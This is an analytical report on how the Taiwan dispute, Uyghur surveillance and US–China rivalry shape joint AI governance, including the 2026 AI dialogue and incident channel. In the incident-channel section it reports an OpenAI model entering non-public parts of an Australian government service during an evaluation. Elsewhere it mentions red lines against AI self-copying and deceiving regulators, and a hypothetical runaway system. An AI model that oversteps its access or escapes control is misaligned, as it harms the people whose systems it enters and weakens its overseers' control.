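# Taiwan, Uyghur surveillance and US–China rivalry as obstacles to joint AI governance

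## Background: Taiwan, Xinjiang and the forms joint AI governance can take

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments have begun to discuss the dangers with each other. Joint AI governance means any arrangement in which the two governments coordinate on those dangers, from exchanging information to accepting limits that each can check. Two disputes that did not begin with AI complicate such coordination. One is over Taiwan, an island democracy that Beijing claims and Washington arms. The other is over Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where the police keep the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, under close electronic surveillance. The two countries also compete more widely for military, economic and technological power, which might make agreement hard even if neither dispute existed.

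Taiwan and AI already come up in the same US–China talks. China's leader, Xi Jinping, met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He then told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. The account does not mention Xinjiang, which is unsurprising, since Beijing regards it as an internal matter.

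### Taiwan's status

The Qing Empire, which ruled China until the 1911 revolution, ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895. Japan gave it up in 1945 to the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland. Four years later the Communist Party won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic of China, and the defeated government withdrew to Taiwan, which still calls itself the Republic of China. Martial law lasted there until 1987. Voters first elected their president directly in 1996, and since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two leading parties three times, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service. Taiwan now has about 23 million people. Few governments recognise it as a state, but *Averting War* (2026), a University of Washington study, notes that it issues its own passports, keeps a professional military and runs its own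 foreign policy.

The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, but under its one-China principle it maintains that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the government in Beijing is China's only legal government. Xi has said that China will seek unification by peaceful means but will not rule out force. Chinese officials call Taiwan a core interest, Beijing's term for a matter on which it says it will not compromise.

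Despite its similar name, the US one-China policy differs from China's one-China principle on whether Taiwan is part of China. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations from 1 January 1979, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) explains that acknowledging the position means noting that China holds it, without endorsing it. Washington therefore keeps official relations with Beijing and unofficial ones with Taipei, and takes no position on who is sovereign over the island. Beijing maintains that every country with which it has diplomatic relations has accepted its principle. Congress has passed legislation urging the US and European governments to keep disputing this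 claim.

Congress wrote the unofficial relationship into law in April 1979 with the Taiwan Relations Act. The text, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, bases the American decision to recognise Beijing on an expectation that Taiwan's future "will be determined by peaceful means", and treats any other method, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter of grave concern. It commits the United States to a policy of providing Taiwan with defensive arms and maintaining the American capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The act does not oblige the United States to defend Taiwan, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* explains that presidents have for decades refused to say whether they would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Its defenders usually argue that Beijing must reckon with American intervention while Taipei cannot count on it, so neither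 has reason to try to settle Taiwan's status unilaterally.

Arms sales were the question that the 1979 settlement left open. In a further communiqué, of August 1982, the Reagan administration told Beijing that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan and intended to reduce the sales gradually. Taiwan's government was alarmed. In July, while the text was still under negotiation, Reagan had authorised a private message to Taiwan's president listing what Washington had not conceded. Those statements are the Six Assurances. In the July version, the United States had not agreed:

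- to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan;
- to consult Beijing before making such sales;
- to mediate between Taipei and Beijing;
- to revise the Taiwan Relations Act;
- to take any position on sovereignty over Taiwan.

The sixth was a promise never to press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. The American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy in Taipei, has published the original cables, which show that the offer to reduce arms sales depended on China continuing to seek a peaceful settlement.

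The assurance about consulting Beijing has become the contested one, partly because of its verb tense. Read literally, it means only that American diplomats had not committed to consulting Beijing in the 1982 negotiations, which leaves open whether a later president might. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares three official versions, finds that their verb tenses differ, and concludes that it is unclear how far the assurances guide future policy. They do not legally bind a president, although Congress has referred to them in eleven laws since 2017. A bill now before Congress would let it review any negotiation with Beijing over arms for Taiwan.

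In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed arms sales to Taiwan "in great detail", and called a pending $14 billion package "a very good negotiating chip". Analysts told the Associated Press that the conversation may have violated the assurance on consultation (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu, 2026, *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties*). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress in June that "we don't consult with the Chinese on these sales", which is hard to reconcile with Trump's account. That month another American diplomat, Michael DeSombre, said that Trump supported the Six Assurances but gave no timeline for the sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). Trump had still not approved the package on 19 November (ABC News, 2026, *Xi tells Trump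 US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*).

Rubio says that American policy on Taiwan has not changed. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes the result of the year's meetings as an "unstrategic ambiguity", meaning that American commitments have become unclear for no purpose. Rubio has the stronger case on the formal position, since the laws and communiqués are the same. However, the Taiwan Relations Act sets neither the amount of arms nor the date of delivery, so a president can hold back many weapons without breaking the law.

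These texts do not prevent Washington and Beijing from signing an agreement on AI, but they can make one harder to reach. Beijing could make its cooperation on AI depend on American restraint over Taiwan. This would be issue linkage, in which progress on one subject depends on the other side's conduct on another. A US president could then delay an arms sale fairly easily, but ending the sales altogether would conflict with the Taiwan Relations Act.

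### The campaign in Xinjiang

The Uyghurs speak a Turkic language, are mostly Muslim, and live mainly in Xinjiang. Since 2014 the Chinese government has conducted a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" there, which it describes as counter-terrorism. Human Rights Watch, a New York-based advocacy group, describes it as the repression of 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. It says the authorities have detained people arbitrarily and without lawyers, some of them in political education camps, and have tortured some detainees. It says they have also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65, and built searchable databases, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch drew on interviews with people who had left the region and on a copy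 of the police's mobile app, which it reverse-engineered between January 2018 and February 2019. This evidence is strong for those years but much weaker for 2026.

### Five forms of joint AI governance

Whether either dispute obstructs joint AI governance depends heavily on the form that governance takes. The term covers activities as different as a meeting between officials and an inspection of a data centre. The five forms below are ordered from the one that requires the least trust and access to the one that requires the most.

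The most modest form of joint AI governance is exchanging information. Officials describe how they see the risks and what rules they have at home, and each side decides what to reveal. American and Chinese officials did this in Geneva in 2024. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) surveys that meeting and other contacts between the two countries. Experts also hold similar conversations unofficially, known as Track II dialogues, which can help prepare for official talks but cannot commit governments.

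An incident channel is a direct line on which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident, such as a system that has escaped its operators' control and is spreading across networks. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed to set one up in September 2026. Such a line is easy to set up but harder to use, because a government that calls has to admit that something has gone wrong and may reveal what its laboratories can build. The warning also does little good if the government receiving it believes the caller is covering up a deliberate attack.

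With a declared norm, both governments state publicly that they will or will not do a certain thing. The existing example is the understanding, reached in talks between Xi and President Joe Biden, that humans and not AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a norm requires no access to anyone's systems, but without access neither government can check whether a person makes the decision in the other's command system. Each therefore relies on the other's word and on the other's interest in keeping its own weapons under control.

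Common testing standards would require the two countries to test AI systems in the same way and treat the same results as signs of danger. Each now has its own documents, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and a Chinese safety standard called TC260-003. One possible starting point is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series in which scientists from both countries proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators. To turn the red line on self-copying into a standard, the two countries would have to agree on which test shows that a model can copy itself, how much help the testers may give it, and what score counts as a failure. Engineers would also have to share their methods, some of which are sensitive. For example, a good test of whether a model can help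 attack a power grid contains a fair amount of information about how to do so.

Verified limits on training or use are the most demanding form of joint governance. The parties agree on a ceiling or a ban, and each gets some means of checking that the other complies. One much-discussed idea is to cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a single model, with inspectors or monitoring devices in the data centres. Nuclear arms control is the obvious precedent, but a discouraging one. Trump said in May 2026 that he had proposed a cap on US, Chinese and Russian warheads to Xi and had received a positive response, but China had until then been cool to the idea. Madhani and colleagues cite Pentagon estimates that China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. That gap may explain China's reluctance, since a country that is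 behind will suspect that a limit is a way of keeping it there. Limits on AI training would also be harder to verify than limits on warheads, because inspectors would have to establish what the chips in a data centre are being used for, which can change from one day to the next, rather than count objects.

The forms are ranked by how much they demand, not by when they appeared. The nuclear norm, for example, ranks above the incident channel but came first. Hostile governments are not limited to the least demanding forms. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, even though nuclear weapons were central to their military competition.

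### What it means to call a dispute an obstacle

People who call Taiwan or Xinjiang an obstacle to AI cooperation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The strongest claim is that a dispute prevents agreement: while it lasts, the two governments will not conclude an arrangement of a given form, even one that both would otherwise want. A single counterexample disproves this claim for that form. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel while the $14 billion arms package was unresolved and the Taiwan dispute continued, so the dispute does not prevent incident channels. It could still prevent verified limits, which would require Chinese and American inspectors to enter buildings that matter to both militaries. Trump was holding back the arms package at the time, and someone could argue that Beijing agreed for that reason. This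 is conjecture about motives, but if it were true, the counterexample would show only that agreement is possible when Washington offers restraint over Taiwan in return.

A weaker claim is that a dispute delays agreement. Governments break off talks in a crisis, resume them later, and end up roughly where they would have been anyway. Evidence for this would be a gap between meetings that one of the parties has attributed to the dispute, since meetings are also postponed for other reasons, such as elections and staff changes. A year's delay matters little for a statement of principles, but it may mean that testing standards arrive after the systems they were meant for.

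A dispute might also narrow an agreement, so that the two countries reach one on time but leave something out or settle for a less demanding form. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy, where the overlap was weak. Surveillance raises privacy questions above all, so a text confined to common ground could easily omit what the police do in Xinjiang. The finding does not show that Xinjiang is the reason for the gap, since the two countries' ideas of privacy might differ just as much without it. Narrowing is the hardest of the three effects to detect, because a cancelled meeting makes the news but a published text doesn't show which clauses nobody proposed because everyone knew they would be rejected.

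## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China have made few official agreements on AI, and none goes beyond a declared norm. They have no common testing standards and have accepted no verified limits on training or use. The table lists each official step and the form of joint governance it comes closest to.

| Date | Step | Closest form of joint governance |
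|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration | Information exchange |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi decide to hold talks on AI | Information exchange, promised |
| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution drafted by the United States, co-sponsored by China | Declared norm, in very general terms |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Information exchange |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution drafted by China, co-sponsored by the United States | Hardly any: it concerns aid more than risk |
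| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Declared norm |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a dialogue | Information exchange, promised |
| 20 September 2026 | AI talks alongside trade talks in New York | Information exchange |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington summit sets up a dialogue and an AI incident channel | Information exchange and incident channel, without working details |
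| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | Declared norm, announced only by the American side |

### The Biden years

The United States and China both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, at a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to study the risks together. The declaration imposes no specific obligations. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. The common ground between Washington and Beijing at the summit therefore covered the risks of AI but not this plan for testing.

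Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months afterwards. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the meeting as the first official bilateral dialogue on AI, with modest outcomes. Even "modest" is generous, because the governments issued no joint statement and did not meet again on AI while Biden was president.

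Each government used its account of the Geneva talks to complain about the other. The White House said that American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said that it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which mainly meant export controls on chips. The American complaint is harder to interpret because the White House did not specify the misuse. It could have meant the surveillance of Uyghurs, but equally cyberattacks or disinformation. The talks are therefore weak evidence that surveillance in Xinjiang has obstructed cooperation on AI.

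The lack of a second meeting may have had more to do with who attended the first. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, describes two delegations with different purposes. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation and treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology governance. Beijing seems to have seen them more like earlier talks on climate change, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the overall relationship. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also conclude that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they urge both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts next time. If they are right, better delegations would remove part of the obstacle, whatever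 happens over Taiwan.

The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations. The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate within international human rights law. Beijing's sponsorship seems surprising given what Human Rights Watch has documented in Xinjiang, but the resolution names no country, appoints nobody to judge compliance and does not bind anyone. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each government could support the other's text while giving up almost nothing, so we can infer little from the two resolutions about what either would accept in an agreement with consequences.

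The Lima statement of November 2024 has more substance. At their last meeting, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. They did not define control. The wording would still be satisfied if an AI system reported incoming missiles, recommended a launch and left a president a few minutes to decide, though few people would find that reassuring. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and the two sides should instead identify red lines acceptable to both. The two governments have not published any such red lines.

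### How the talks restarted

The next official talks on AI came in September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. An American election, a change of president and a trade war all happened between the two talks, so the length of the gap alone is little evidence of Taiwan's effect on them.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They also discussed arms sales to Taiwan during the visit. On 19 May, in answer to a question at a daily press briefing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. Guo said that the two countries needed to work together to improve the governance of AI. He gave no date, agenda or list of participants, and did not say which risks the talks would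 cover.

Trade negotiators on both sides now do most of the coordination on AI, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters, whereas the 2024 talks followed a diplomatic and scientific track. The analysis gives a practical reason, which is that the trade teams meet often and have a fairly stable channel. It predicts that the AI talks will lean towards trade questions as a result, including export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander instead recommend a modest exchange of technical practice about cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, with export controls left out. The Fudan analysis seems the better guide to what officials are likely to do, because negotiators who spend most of their time on tariffs and chips will find it hard to keep chips out of the AI talks. Having them run the talks also makes it easier to link AI to other issues,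 most readily trade.

It is also unclear whether trade officials can carry out an AI agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Without agencies that can do this, it warns, endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". This warning predicted the autumn's events well.

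Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters on 4 September that the two countries were planning their first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was to lead them. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, but for economic and trade talks. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has AI in its headline but only one sentence about it, at the end, saying that the teams had also discussed it. A separate and more substantial session may have taken place without publicity, but on the public evidence AI was one item in a trade negotiation.

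### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that during the visit Xi acknowledged the two countries compete in AI but said they had even more reasons to cooperate. Both governments then published lists of results, which are the main texts recording what they have agreed on AI so far.

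The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The administration released it late on a Friday night, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the passage on AI, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agree on a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general and does not imply abilities beyond human ones.

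AI is the seventh of eight items on China's list, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published in English as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The item closely matches the American version in substance. Both governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both mention a channel for incidents.

The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the subject. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list, which includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", never uses the new term. Xinhua also wrote "artificial intelligence" in its account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later. Either Beijing agreed to the term and then did not use it, or the White House overstated what Xi had accepted. The word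 itself hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the later understanding in Shenzhen, which also rests on an American official's description of what Xi agreed to.

A smaller difference is that the Chinese list puts the next exchange in November 2026, whereas the White House promised it by November. Both governments describe it as the "next" exchange, which suggests that they count the conversation in New York as the first.

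Neither government said who would lead the dialogue, how often it would meet or what it was supposed to produce. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the one-page Chinese statement as giving few details and the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the small steps worthwhile. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between two leaders can.

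The agreement was thin partly because the American administration did not want a more demanding one in September, for stated reasons that had nothing to do with Taiwan or Xinjiang. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote afterward that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Xi's public position is nearly the reverse, though it is unclear what he would accept in practice. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, cites a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July on building "a just and equitable system for global AI governance".

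### What the incident channel lacks

The AI incident channel is the most concrete measure the two governments have agreed on. Bessent pressed for it before the summit, when the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. That phrase is the closest anyone has publicly come to defining a threshold, and neither government kept it in its September text. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what sort of notice each side would give.

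Little had changed by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after receiving an alert. Bessent had added only that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

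A case mentioned by EconoTimes shows why the missing threshold for a serious incident matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. The channel seems to be meant for cases like this, in which a model enters a foreign government's computers without permission. But nobody seems to have been harmed, and the country affected was neither China nor the United States. An American official deciding whether to call Beijing about it would find no guidance in either text.

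The phrase "its own models" is also hard to apply. Private companies build the most advanced systems in the United States, so Washington can pass on only what those companies tell it, and neither government has described any requirement for companies to report incidents for this purpose. Many Chinese models have downloadable weights, so anyone can run a copy. If an American criminal used a Chinese model to attack a Chinese bank, it is not obvious which government would have to warn the other.

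In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical accident as an attack. This is a strong objection, but the channel still has some value because a government that wants to explain itself can do so quickly, even without an agreed threshold for giving notice. Without that threshold, however, neither government has reason to expect a warning, so it can't infer anything from the other's silence.

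The two governments also lack a means of verification, which may be hard to establish. If one hid an incident, the other would usually find out only by spying or by suffering the consequences. They could agree on a threshold fairly soon if they wanted to, but checking compliance would require access to company records, which neither government has offered.

China's September list also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A runaway AI system spreading through military networks would fall under both arrangements, and the governments have not explained how the two would work together. The danger is that a warning goes to finance officials but not to the generals, who would then have to interpret the incident without it.

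### Bessent's agenda for November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of what the dialogue might do, in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the prepared text. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

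The part about testing points towards common testing standards, which the two governments have never attempted, but each side could describe how it tests and still keep its own methods. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow whom EconoTimes cites, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even that.

This was also an American agenda, and EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority over important decisions as areas of work. Beijing may well have agreed to discuss both, and Xi's remarks in Shenzhen nine days later suggest that it welcomed at least the discussion of human control. The table has no row for this agenda because one party's speech about what it expects to discuss is not an agreement. Bessent's description also gave no threshold for alerts and no way to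 check what the other side reports.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Trump cautioned that AI rules could slow innovation, whereas Xi wanted people to keep control of AI, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

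The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, and called it one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes the interview at length. It contains three versions of the understanding:

- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
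- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The three versions describe different commitments. The first covers every military decision, down to a single drone's choice of target. Taken literally, it would also raise doubts about automated defences, such as warship guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an order. The other two apply only to major actions, and Bessent did not define "major". Under those versions, an army could let machines pick targets throughout a war that a human had started. The narrower reading is more plausible because Bessent came back to it and neither military is likely to have given up automated defences in a conversation between leaders.

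In Lima, the two governments spoke of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Describing the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent spoke of humans being involved, a standard an officer could meet by approving a plan he had no time to read. The Shenzhen understanding therefore extends beyond the Lima statement to conventional war, but its requirement there is probably weaker.

China's own account neither confirms nor denies the understanding Bessent described. Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but does not mention military decisions or any agreement on AI. Bessent probably didn't invent the understanding, since Xi's phrase is broad enough to include it and Beijing had accepted the same idea for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But in 2024 both governments endorsed a specific sentence that anyone could hold them to, whereas in 2026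 only the American side has announced an understanding, in an interview and in varying words. China could therefore later deploy an autonomous weapon without breaking any promise it had published.

Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It would also be very hard to verify. A drone that asks a human for permission and one that does not can be the same machine with different software, and an operator could switch between the two during a battle. Bessent insisted that the understanding was separate from the competition between the two countries. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

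### The missing November exchange and the summit in Miami

The dialogue's next exchange was due in November. As of 17 November, EconoTimes reported, the governments had not announced a date for it separate from the Shenzhen summit, and neither appears to have said since then that it took place. Officials may have discussed AI on the margins in Shenzhen, and the two governments may count that as the exchange, which would fit Bessent's earlier statement that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue. The exchange may also have been delayed. A delay of a few weeks would mean little, and nothing on the public record connects one to Taiwan. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogue has met, which is an odd start for a body meant to prevent misunderstandings.

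Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. Their main unfinished business is trade, and AsiaOne reports that the planned tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce both seem to be left to that meeting. There is no sign of a planned AI agreement, and the wider summit is an unpromising place for one. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, had already reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that Washington was stripping the G20's agenda of substance and treating the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders. The two leaders could still use the meeting to name the officials who will answer the incident channel, or to publish a sentence on military AI that both governments sign.

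## How disputes over Taiwan interrupt talks on other subjects

China has suspended official talks with the United States twice since 2022 in protest over Taiwan, and in September 2026 it reportedly threatened to cancel a summit for the same reason. None of the suspended talks concerned AI, but some covered climate change and nuclear weapons, where a failure to cooperate could hurt both countries badly. China could also suspend AI talks, despite the importance of the subject.

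### Why Beijing links Taiwan to other subjects

Issue linkage means making progress on one subject depend on conduct in another. It can be a threat (no climate talks while you sell these weapons) or an offer (we will buy your soybeans if you don't sell these weapons). The alternative is to keep subjects separate, so that officials keep discussing nuclear weapons however bad the quarrel over Taiwan gets. The Biden administration favoured this approach for arms control and called it "compartmentalization", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

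Suspending talks appeals to Beijing because it does China little harm and is easy to reverse. Military exercises, by contrast, cost money and risk a collision, and trade sanctions hurt Chinese firms as well as American ones. To resume talks, Beijing only has to agree to a new date. When China broke off nuclear talks in July 2024, its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, announced the suspension and the terms for ending it at the same time. He said China was ready to keep communicating if the United States respected its "core interests", as Liang reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024).

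Suspending talks lets Beijing put pressure on Washington only if Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does. This was probably true of the nuclear talks. American officials hoped to learn about China's growing arsenal, whereas China, with far fewer warheads, had good reason not to discuss it. If both governments want talks equally, suspending them hurts Beijing as much as Washington, so the threat is not very credible.

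### The record since 2022

The table lists the main cases in which a dispute over Taiwan stopped talks, threatened to stop them, or failed to.

| Date | What happened over Taiwan | What Beijing did | Effect on talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited the island | Suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks | Climate talks resumed after about three months; the leaders agreed to restore military talks after about 15 |
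| December 2023 to April 2024 | Washington approved $375 million in arms sales and $2 billion in military financing | Kept to the plan for AI talks | Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 |
| July 2024 | Washington had approved another $660 million in arms sales in June | Suspended nuclear arms-control talks | Neither government appears to have announced a new round |
| November 2024 | The quarrel over arms sales continued | Joined the Lima statement on nuclear weapons | The leaders reached agreement four months after the suspension |
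| December 2025 | Washington approved a record package of about $11 billion | Held live-fire drills around Taiwan | Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and set up an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | A $14 billion package awaited Trump's approval | Reportedly threatened to cancel the Washington summit | Trump approved no new sale, and the summit went ahead |

Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, describes how climate and military talks both stopped after the visit in an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, written shortly before the September 2026 summit. Climate talks restarted after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but military talks did not resume until the leaders met near San Francisco a year later.

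At the San Francisco meeting, the two sides also promised talks on AI. There is little evidence that the quarrel over Pelosi's visit had been holding these up. AI had only recently become a subject for leaders, and an unrelated quarrel over a Chinese balloon had damaged relations earlier in 2023. At most, the suspension may have contributed to a delay of some months.

China's 2024 suspension of nuclear arms control talks with the United States is more directly relevant because those talks were about catastrophic risk. The two governments had held one round in November 2023. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that repeated US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for further talks. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's lead by refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued, and that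 this made an arms race more likely.

Beijing may have had other reasons. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (Kulacki, 2024), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes that Lin also complained of other American behaviour. The November round had disappointed both delegations. The Americans wanted more openness about China's nuclear forces, and the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". A Track II meeting in Shanghai four months later seems to have gone little better, and one long-standing Chinese participant said he had "lost heart".

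Kulacki thinks it highly likely that such opinions, which reached senior officials, contributed to the decision. That seems plausible. If he is right, the dispute over Taiwan gave Beijing a reason to leave talks it no longer expected much from, and a freeze on arms sales might not have kept the talks going.

It is unclear when, or whether, the 2024 suspension ended. Trump and Xi have returned to the subject, discussing nuclear arms with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) says the meeting could prove historic or become "a quickly forgotten photo op". But an hour's conversation does not replace the expert consultations that stopped in 2024, in which officials would have had to work out the details.

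### The threat to cancel the September summit

On 12 September 2026, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that China intended to cancel the leaders' meeting if Washington approved any new arms sales to Taiwan beforehand. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026), cited "multiple sources familiar with bilateral ties" but did not name them. Beijing had not yet officially announced that Xi would visit.

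Later accounts, such as the Hindustan Times article *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), usually tie the threat to the $14 billion package. That package was certainly the main sale in question, but Kyodo's wording covers any new sale. If Beijing objected only to the package, Trump might have avoided a cancellation by approving a small part of it, but that would not have worked if Beijing objected to any new sale.

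Washington had more to lose than usual if the summit was cancelled. Kyodo reported that Trump placed great importance on it and was apparently eager for a diplomatic success before the November midterm elections. Linkage should work under these conditions, and Trump approved no new arms sale to Taiwan before Xi arrived. But he had already held the package back for months, so the threat of cancellation may not have changed his decision.

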